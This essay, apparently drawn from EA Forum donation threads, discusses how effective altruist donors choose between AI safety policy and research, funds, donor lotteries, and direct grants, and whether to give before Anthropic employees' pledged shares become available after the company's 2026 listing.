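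That November Grilo challenged Dickens over the size of the risk. Dickens had roughly guessed a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within the decade, while his own estimate was below one in a million. He noted that if deaths from AI followed the pattern of war deaths, a 6% chance of extinction would imply a 239% chance of losing a tenth of the population, which is impossible.

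Dickens replied that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone or no one, so the pattern from wars did not apply. He also said the answer should depend mostly on other models, even for someone 99% confident in Grilo's. This second point is hard to dispute, because giving just 1% weight to the 6% estimate gives a risk of at least 0.06%, 600 times Grilo's upper limit. Grilo did not list his donations in the 2024 or 2025 thread, so those threads don't show whether he went on to fund animal welfare.

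The user vsrinivas stayed with global health and climate. In 2022 they found it easier to start with donations whose effects they could understand, though they wanted to become more comfortable with failure. They also asked how to compare groups working on existential risk. In 2023 they gave $37,000 to GiveWell's top charities fund and the Against Malaria Foundation, and $35,000 to climate organisations. Of the nearly $120,000 they gave in 2025, about $66,000 went to GiveWell "in the shadow of USAID cuts" (reductions in US foreign aid), about $30,000 to basic science, and about $21,000 to climate work.

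GMcGowan, a large donor to the LTFF in 2020, gave nearly £30,000 to campaigns for UK housing reform in 2021 because the government was interested and British groups lacked money, while Open Philanthropy funded such work in the US. In Tremlett's 2024 thread, GMcGowan named only the Humane League's UK branch. Joseph_Chu, who had supported AIGS Canada in 2023, added the Humane League in 2024 after a Forum debate persuaded them of the case for animal welfare.

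### Michael Dickens's case for advocacy

Dickens had leaned towards longtermism for over a decade but had never donated directly to reduce existential risk. He disliked the cause, partly because people in it often disregarded animals. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he concluded that he had let this dislike override his reasoning. He now considered AI the most important risk and policy work more promising than technical research.

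He began his argument against funding research by comparing donations to votes. A vote matters only when it breaks a tie, and a donation to research matters only if it brings total spending up to the amount needed. His median guess was that solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would cost about $100 billion, while the world would spend only about $1 billion. Both guesses were very uncertain, so a donation still had some chance of making the difference.

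From this he built a rough model in which a policy donation was worth about three times as much as a research donation. More pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. It fell below one if researchers had close to an even chance of solving alignment without government action.

The result depends heavily on the range of possible costs. Dickens put the middle half of his estimates between $1 billion and $1 trillion. When he raised the lower figure to $10 billion, the value of a research donation fell almost to zero. His stated guess was $100 billion, which is the median of the narrower range. The median of the wider range is about $32 billion. His stated beliefs therefore favoured policy by far more than three to one. He said he had chosen policy before building the model, and would have changed it if its result had contradicted that choice. The model is useful for seeing which assumptions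 matter, but adds little independent support for his choice.

He cited growing public concern and wide support for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, as reasons to fund policy work. He preferred policy advocacy to policy research, partly because advocacy received less money. He also thought going from no regulation to mediocre regulation mattered more than going from mediocre to good. After spending an hour or two on each organisation, he decided to give $30,000 to PauseAI US, $5,000 to PauseAI Global and $5,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests ways of explaining AI risk to the public.

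Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund, urged Dickens not to fund PauseAI US, saying the group's protest against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon" had misled participants about what that work was. Dickens agreed that the message was misleading but did not think the organisers had meant to deceive anyone, and he kept PauseAI US near the top of his list. Donors who agreed that AI policy matters still chose different organisations. Zach Stein-Perlman, the largest AI safety donor in the following year's thread, wrote that Dickens's ranking was roughly the opposite of his own beliefs, which rested largely on other people's judgment.

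The most serious objection came from the blogger Scott Alexander, in a comment with 127 points. Dickens had argued that safety advocates should work against AI companies, because people who tried to influence the companies from within had mostly failed. One of his examples was the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in return for a board seat. Alexander replied that Dickens had left out successes, such as Abraham Lincoln, who gained power in a government that enforced slavery and then ended slavery. He suggested that if people worried about alignment had never founded AI companies, AI might be one to five years less advanced, but the leading companies might care far less about safety.

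Alexander thought the outcome might depend on how much alignment work the companies did once AI was rapidly speeding up research. He imagined executives at OpenAI deciding whether to assign alignment work to 10% or 20% of their copies of GPT-6, which did not yet exist. If activism turned those executives against the whole subject, even five laws like SB 1047 might not make up for it. He was undecided overall but most hopeful about preparing for a pause campaign later, when the danger would be more obvious.

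Dickens accepted the point about one-sided examples and said it had made him less certain. He replied that the rest of Alexander's argument assumed that alignment is fairly easy, that AI will improve gradually enough for such decisions to matter, and that company leaders are open to persuasion. Alexander agreed that he was assuming gradual progress, but thought the last assumption was almost trivial, since the companies already had alignment teams and presumably held meetings about their budgets. His example shows only that executives can be persuaded to adjust a budget, not that they would accept rules that cost them profits, which is what Dickens doubted.

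A year later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens was even warier of AI safety groups that might be seeking power or losing sight of extinction risk. He wanted a global ban on superintelligent AI until its developers could prove it safe. He did not expect the campaign for one to succeed, but called it the least bad of several bad plans. He put the chance of catastrophe at around 50% and thought if humanity survived, it would be through luck.

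He had become more confident in peaceful protest after reviewing the research, although the best studies covered nationwide protests and PauseAI's protests were small. He also valued PauseAI US for its letter-writing campaigns to Congress, which he believed no other group was running. He planned to give it another $40,000.

Dickens saw a new argument for funding work on making AI good for animals. If there is a 20% chance that an AI aligned with human goals won't treat animals well, an extra dollar might do more good on that problem than on AI safety, because work on it gets much less than 20% of the funding that AI safety gets. Dickens still chose PauseAI US because advocacy for a pause was also badly underfunded, and a pause would leave more time to work on both problems. He left open whether to support Bores and Scott Wiener, whose state bills he considered far too weak to prevent extinction.

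One reader replied that Dickens's posts had inspired much of their giving. They had donated almost $30,000 over the previous year, 70% of it to AI policy groups.

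## When to give and who should choose the recipient

Donors who have settled on AI safety still have to choose a recipient, and few people with ordinary jobs have time to compare research groups. Some leave the choice to a fund, some enter a lottery for the right to make it, and others look for small grants that only they are likely to notice. Donors also have to decide whether to give this year or wait. That decision became harder when Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, listed its shares in November 2026, because its employees have pledged billions of dollars in stock to charity.

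### Leaving the choice to a fund

In 2019, almost all of Linch's donations went to the LTFF after only light research. Linch explained in weeatquince's thread that the research had turned up no significant opportunity that the fund's managers seemed likely to have missed. Linch also made some much smaller gifts to individuals, believing on the basis of local knowledge, but with little confidence, that they would do more good than an average LTFF grant.

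In the same thread, Aaron Gertler said he rarely researched his own donations because they were tiny compared with the movement's total funding and he thought his time did more good at work. In 2020, G Gordon Worley funded groups Worley already had views about, then gave the leftover money to the Long-Term Future Fund.

Deferring to a fund makes sense for someone with little time and no special information, but it has drawbacks. AlasdairGives, commenting on MichaelA's 2020 post, found the EA Funds process somewhat lacking in transparency. Giving through a fund also left donors disconnected from the charities, so AlasdairGives planned token gifts to several charities just to get on their mailing lists.

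### Donor lotteries

Linch would have preferred a donor lottery to the LTFF in 2019. The lottery was closed when Linch was using up an employer's matching scheme, and Facebook's separate matching offer was too complicated to combine with it.

The appeal of a lottery is easiest to see with numbers. Someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pool has a 5% chance of directing the whole $100,000, so the expected sum is still $5,000. The difference lies in the research. Suppose that 40 hours of work would lead any donor to a recipient that does 20% more good per dollar:

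| | Gives $5,000 directly | Enters the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of directing money | 100% | 5% |
| Sum to direct | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected sum | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected hours of research | 40 | 2 |
| Expected gain from research | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If twenty donors each gave $5,000 and spent 40 hours on their own research, they would spend 800 hours in total. With a lottery, only the winner does the research, and the group gets the same expected benefit from 40 hours. The winner can also justify spending much longer than that. In 2019, jpaddison argued that charities will put more effort into answering questions from someone with a large sum to give. He considered the lottery strictly better than his other options, though he disclosed that he had helped build CEA's version.

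A lottery is "strictly better" only for a donor who doesn't mind the risk of losing and having no money to direct, and only if the winner's last dollar does about as much good as the first. Lorenzo Buonanno thought the second condition held for small donations to established charities, and put €10,000 into the 2021 lottery. JoshYou, another entrant in Gertler's thread that year, still made a few direct gifts to keep up the habit of choosing where to give.

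Donors could also choose the size of the pool. In 2020 the pools were $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000, and Mathieu Putz chose the $100,000 pool. Putz would rather have lost the $20,000 pool than won it, because that sum was large enough to require careful research but perhaps too small to justify delaying any career opportunities. Winning $100,000 would justify taking time off and let Putz find out whether he enjoyed grantmaking. Putz ruled out the largest pool because $100,000 was already enough for that.

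Putz also guessed that the best amount for one person to control was very roughly $100,000, but wasn't sure of the order of magnitude. Putz thought people giving up to a few thousand dollars may do too little research, while people directing millions may tilt the whole movement's spending towards their own unusual preferences. In the same thread, Denis Drescher planned to put 6,000 Swiss francs into the $500,000 pool, for a little over a 1% chance of directing it.

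Donor lotteries make the threads harder to interpret. An entry that says only "donor lottery" doesn't show which cause eventually received the money, and a winner may pass it on to a fund, as Putz thought possible.

### Small donors who make their own grants

The best argument for choosing recipients directly is that some donors know things fund managers don't. In 2021 weeatquince moved £10,000 into a donor-advised fund to spend on new projects, especially in policy for the long-term future. A grant of £15,000 to £30,000 could pay someone's salary for six to twelve months, which might persuade them to risk their career on a new idea.

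weeatquince had seen such grants work from both sides. A grant of about £15,000 had once prompted weeatquince to work full time for the movement's London group. Later weeatquince put about the same amount into helping a British parliamentary group on future generations to expand, and afterwards went to work for it. That makes weeatquince an interested judge of the second grant, although few donors had watched the results so closely.

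weeatquince also thought the LTFF had a gap. It received many applications for policy projects, including several weeatquince knew of, but did not appear to fund any. weeatquince's "charitable guess" was that the managers lacked the expertise to assess them. If that was right, a donor who worked in policy could find good projects the fund would turn down. The claim rests on one applicant's view from outside, and the managers may have had other reasons.

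Others looked for temporary funding gaps. In 2021 FGH and a partner supported a group that studies social movements while it was between two larger grants. FGH kept in touch with the founder to ask questions and help with ideas, and came to think that medium-sized donors could add advice as well as money. SimonM spent about 20 hours that year deciding where to send 50,000 Swiss francs and was still not fully comfortable with the result.

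Donors who wait for a special opportunity may not find one. MichaelA, who hosted the 2020 thread, admitted two years later to giving nothing for a couple of years despite taking the 10% Pledge. MichaelA had expected to be most useful by getting promising projects started quickly, but had found nothing especially good and had also "kind-of procrastinated".

A much larger donor went further in choosing for himself. In 2025 a Forum user who had sold some of his OpenAI shares for the first time reported directing about $460,000. Of this, $360,000 was his own money, and the rest came from a budget that the funding platform Manifund had given him to distribute. At first he saw himself as giving on behalf of the AI safety community and funded things he believed it ought to support. Looking back, he would have given one of those recipients about half as much and would not have paid for a public debate.

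He now wanted to fund people whose work he was unusually excited about, because he controlled only a tiny share of the field's money and had spent years developing unusual views. He decided the best use of his next budget might be to hire research assistants for himself.

This is the sort of personal preference that worried Putz, but it does less harm at this scale. If many donors each back their own judgment with modest sums, their mistakes will partly cancel out, and they may support good work that no committee would agree on. The argument doesn't apply to donors without research experience, for whom picking whatever seems most exciting is probably worse than giving to the LTFF.

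### How the FTX collapse changed the choice

When FTX failed in November 2022, many projects lost expected funding at once, and donors had to decide whether to help people they knew or give to professional grantmakers. In the comments on Lizka and MichaelA's post, Vasco Grilo asked Joel Becker, who was holding money back for people he knew through work, whether it would be better to give to EA Funds, which could consider applications from anyone affected.

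Becker agreed that the fund managers were less biased and better at making grants. But applications took time that both applicants and managers were short of, and someone who already knew the people involved could give without an application. Becker was willing to accept worse decisions to save people in trouble some time and stress.

Devon Fritz objected to Grilo's suggestion for another reason. He thought too many people already deferred to EA Funds, and that FTX had shown the danger of organisations depending on one or two funders to survive. Grilo replied that because wealth is so unevenly distributed, recruiting more large funders might raise more money than encouraging many small ones. He also expected a specialist to choose better than the typical member of the movement. They agreed that more professional grantmakers with differing views would help. This would address the worry about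 everyone sharing the same blind spots, but it would do less for an organisation that needs money before any committee can meet.

Several donors changed their plans. MichaelA contacted about six people who had recommended grants for FTX and offered to consider funding their most urgent projects with donations MichaelA had put off. FGH expected to bring forward some giving from later years. The user btdrawer had begun spreading donations across more funds and charities, in case one team of experts failed.

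Will Bradshaw, who had mainly used the donor lottery or EA Funds, stopped giving through CEA until he had more confidence in its finances and legal position. He also objected to what he saw as EA Funds' lack of openness about its spending, writing, "This makes my job harder!" He still wanted experts to choose for him, but losing trust in one set led him to switch that year from the longtermist causes he usually favoured to a fund run by Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities.

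### Investing to give

A donor who waits can earn a return, learn more and respond to new opportunities. In 2020 several donors found these advantages persuasive. MichaelDickens invested his entire donation budget, which was very small because his income was low that year. He reasoned that if the best time to give was either now or centuries from now, giving a few years too late would do much less harm than giving centuries too early. He worried most that he would become less altruistic and never donate the money.

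MichaelA estimated a 30% to 80% chance that an extra dollar would do more good if invested than if donated right away, but still planned to give 10% of income and invest a larger share. Another user, jackmalde, was unsure which cause to support and saved everything, then found that Giving What We Can asks members not to let "donation debt" build up over many years. Its director, Luke Freeman, confirmed that paying into a donor-advised fund counts as keeping the pledge. Using such a fund also reduces the risk that worried Dickens, because the donor can't take the money back.

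GMcGowan leaned towards giving now instead, partly because the present might be an unusually influential time. GMcGowan also thought the movement had already invested most of its resources in people's training, growing organisations and Open Philanthropy's endowment, so small donors had less reason to save as well.

The case for waiting to donate depends on how long money will stay useful. At an assumed return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,400 in five years. Waiting the full five years therefore breaks even if there is about a 29% chance that, by then, the important decisions about AI will be over and safety donations will no longer matter. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher should give sooner, unless they expect to find much better opportunities by waiting.

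By 2024, some donors were planning over much shorter periods. Ben_West wrote in Tremlett's thread that year that his donor-advised fund was mainly for AI safety work premised on artificial general intelligence arriving within five years. He could hold the money for a year in case something good came up, but holding it for decades, as Dickens had contemplated, would defeat the purpose. Dickens had also begun giving to AI policy groups by 2024.

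### Giving before Anthropic's employees do

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics and usually gives away half of his income, gave a different reason to donate soon. He pointed out that many Anthropic employees shared the movement's outlook and might soon have billions of dollars to donate. The charities he most wanted to support might then have more money than they could use well, because hiring people and expanding programmes takes time.

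He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. If he had $200,000, he could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. Giving the second $100,000 now would raise this year's funding by 9%, while giving it next year would raise that year's funding by only 1%.

Kaufman did not estimate how much less good the later money would do. A simple assumption is that the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding, so doubling the funding halves it. If funding doubles in a year, a donor who waits that year and earns 7% has $1.07 for every dollar, but it does only as much good as about 54 cents would have done earlier. The investment would have to double in that year to do as much good as giving at the start, and with the tenfold increase in Kaufman's example, it would have to grow tenfold.

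When a reader asked about this curve, Kaufman said his argument depended more on the benefits of steady growth. A charity with $1.2 million this year can hire and train the people it will need to use $10 million well. He also regretted not giving more to the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

The Forum copy of Kaufman's post received 183 points, compared with 33 for the donation thread that opened 11 days later. Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, and that its employees might have to wait a long time to sell their shares or might prefer other causes. Readers added that people who become rich often keep more than they once intended, and that the movement had already relied too heavily on FTX money that did not exist.

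One reader made a more technical objection. By the reader's estimate, funding related to effective altruism was around $900 million a year, so a tenfold increase would require about $9 billion, or 3% of the $300 billion valuation Kaufman had used. Large funders could also see the new money coming. If they expected donations to do less good later, they should already have moved some spending forward, which would shrink the advantage of giving early. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the value of a dollar would fall by anything like 90%, but it is less convincing for groups that the large funders avoid.

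The likely effect also varies by recipient. Another reader noted that Anthropic employees probably won't give much to PauseAI, which wants to stop the kind of work their company does. Much of their stock is pledged to registered charities, so it can't pay for political campaigns. Kaufman had been taking a reduced salary from his employer, SecureBio, in place of donating. He later stopped, partly because SecureBio was a registered charity that the new donors could fund. He and his wife, Julia Wise, had lately favoured political donations.

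The couple followed Kaufman's advice about timing. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman (2026) reported that they had given half of their income since 2014 but gave 81%, or $142,488, in 2025. They took $72,000 from savings outside their retirement accounts to do this. Their net worth still rose by 18% after inflation because their retirement investments did well, so few donors could copy them as comfortably. By then, Kaufman's main concern was that very powerful AI would arrive soon and the chance to influence it would pass, and the coming wave of donations was a secondary reason.

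### What the listing changed

Kaufman had cited the prediction market Manifold, where the median forecast for Anthropic's listing was June 2027. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, about seven months before the forecast date. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, five times the figure in his post.

Some employees could raise cash even before that. Gülen (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had started a share sale for current and former employees, worth $5 billion to $6 billion depending on how many took part. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that employees, former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $26 billion. Further blocks of shares become available for sale from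 15 December. These figures are limits on sales and don't show how much anyone has sold or donated.

Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reported that a lockup bars most holders from selling for up to 180 days and the seven founders for up to 365. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but can legally change their minds. Although the listing came early, much of the money may reach donors only around the time forecasters had expected the listing.

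About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. Canelakes cited an estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in roughly $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each.

Nobody knows how much of that $76 billion will go to causes the movement favours, or how quickly. If a tenth went to them, spread evenly over ten years, it would add about $760 million a year and nearly double the $900 million that Kaufman's reader estimated. Under the simple assumption above, an extra dollar would then do a little over half as much good as it does now. The money could also arrive more slowly, since employees can leave shares in donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement.

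Some established funders have already increased their giving. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, AsiaOne reported. Kaufman's reader expected large funders to make this kind of adjustment, but GiveWell works in global health, so the increase is only weak evidence about AI safety. An AI safety donor who gives this December will still be giving before most of the employees' money arrives, and has the most reason to hurry if the recipient is a registered charity that needs time to grow.
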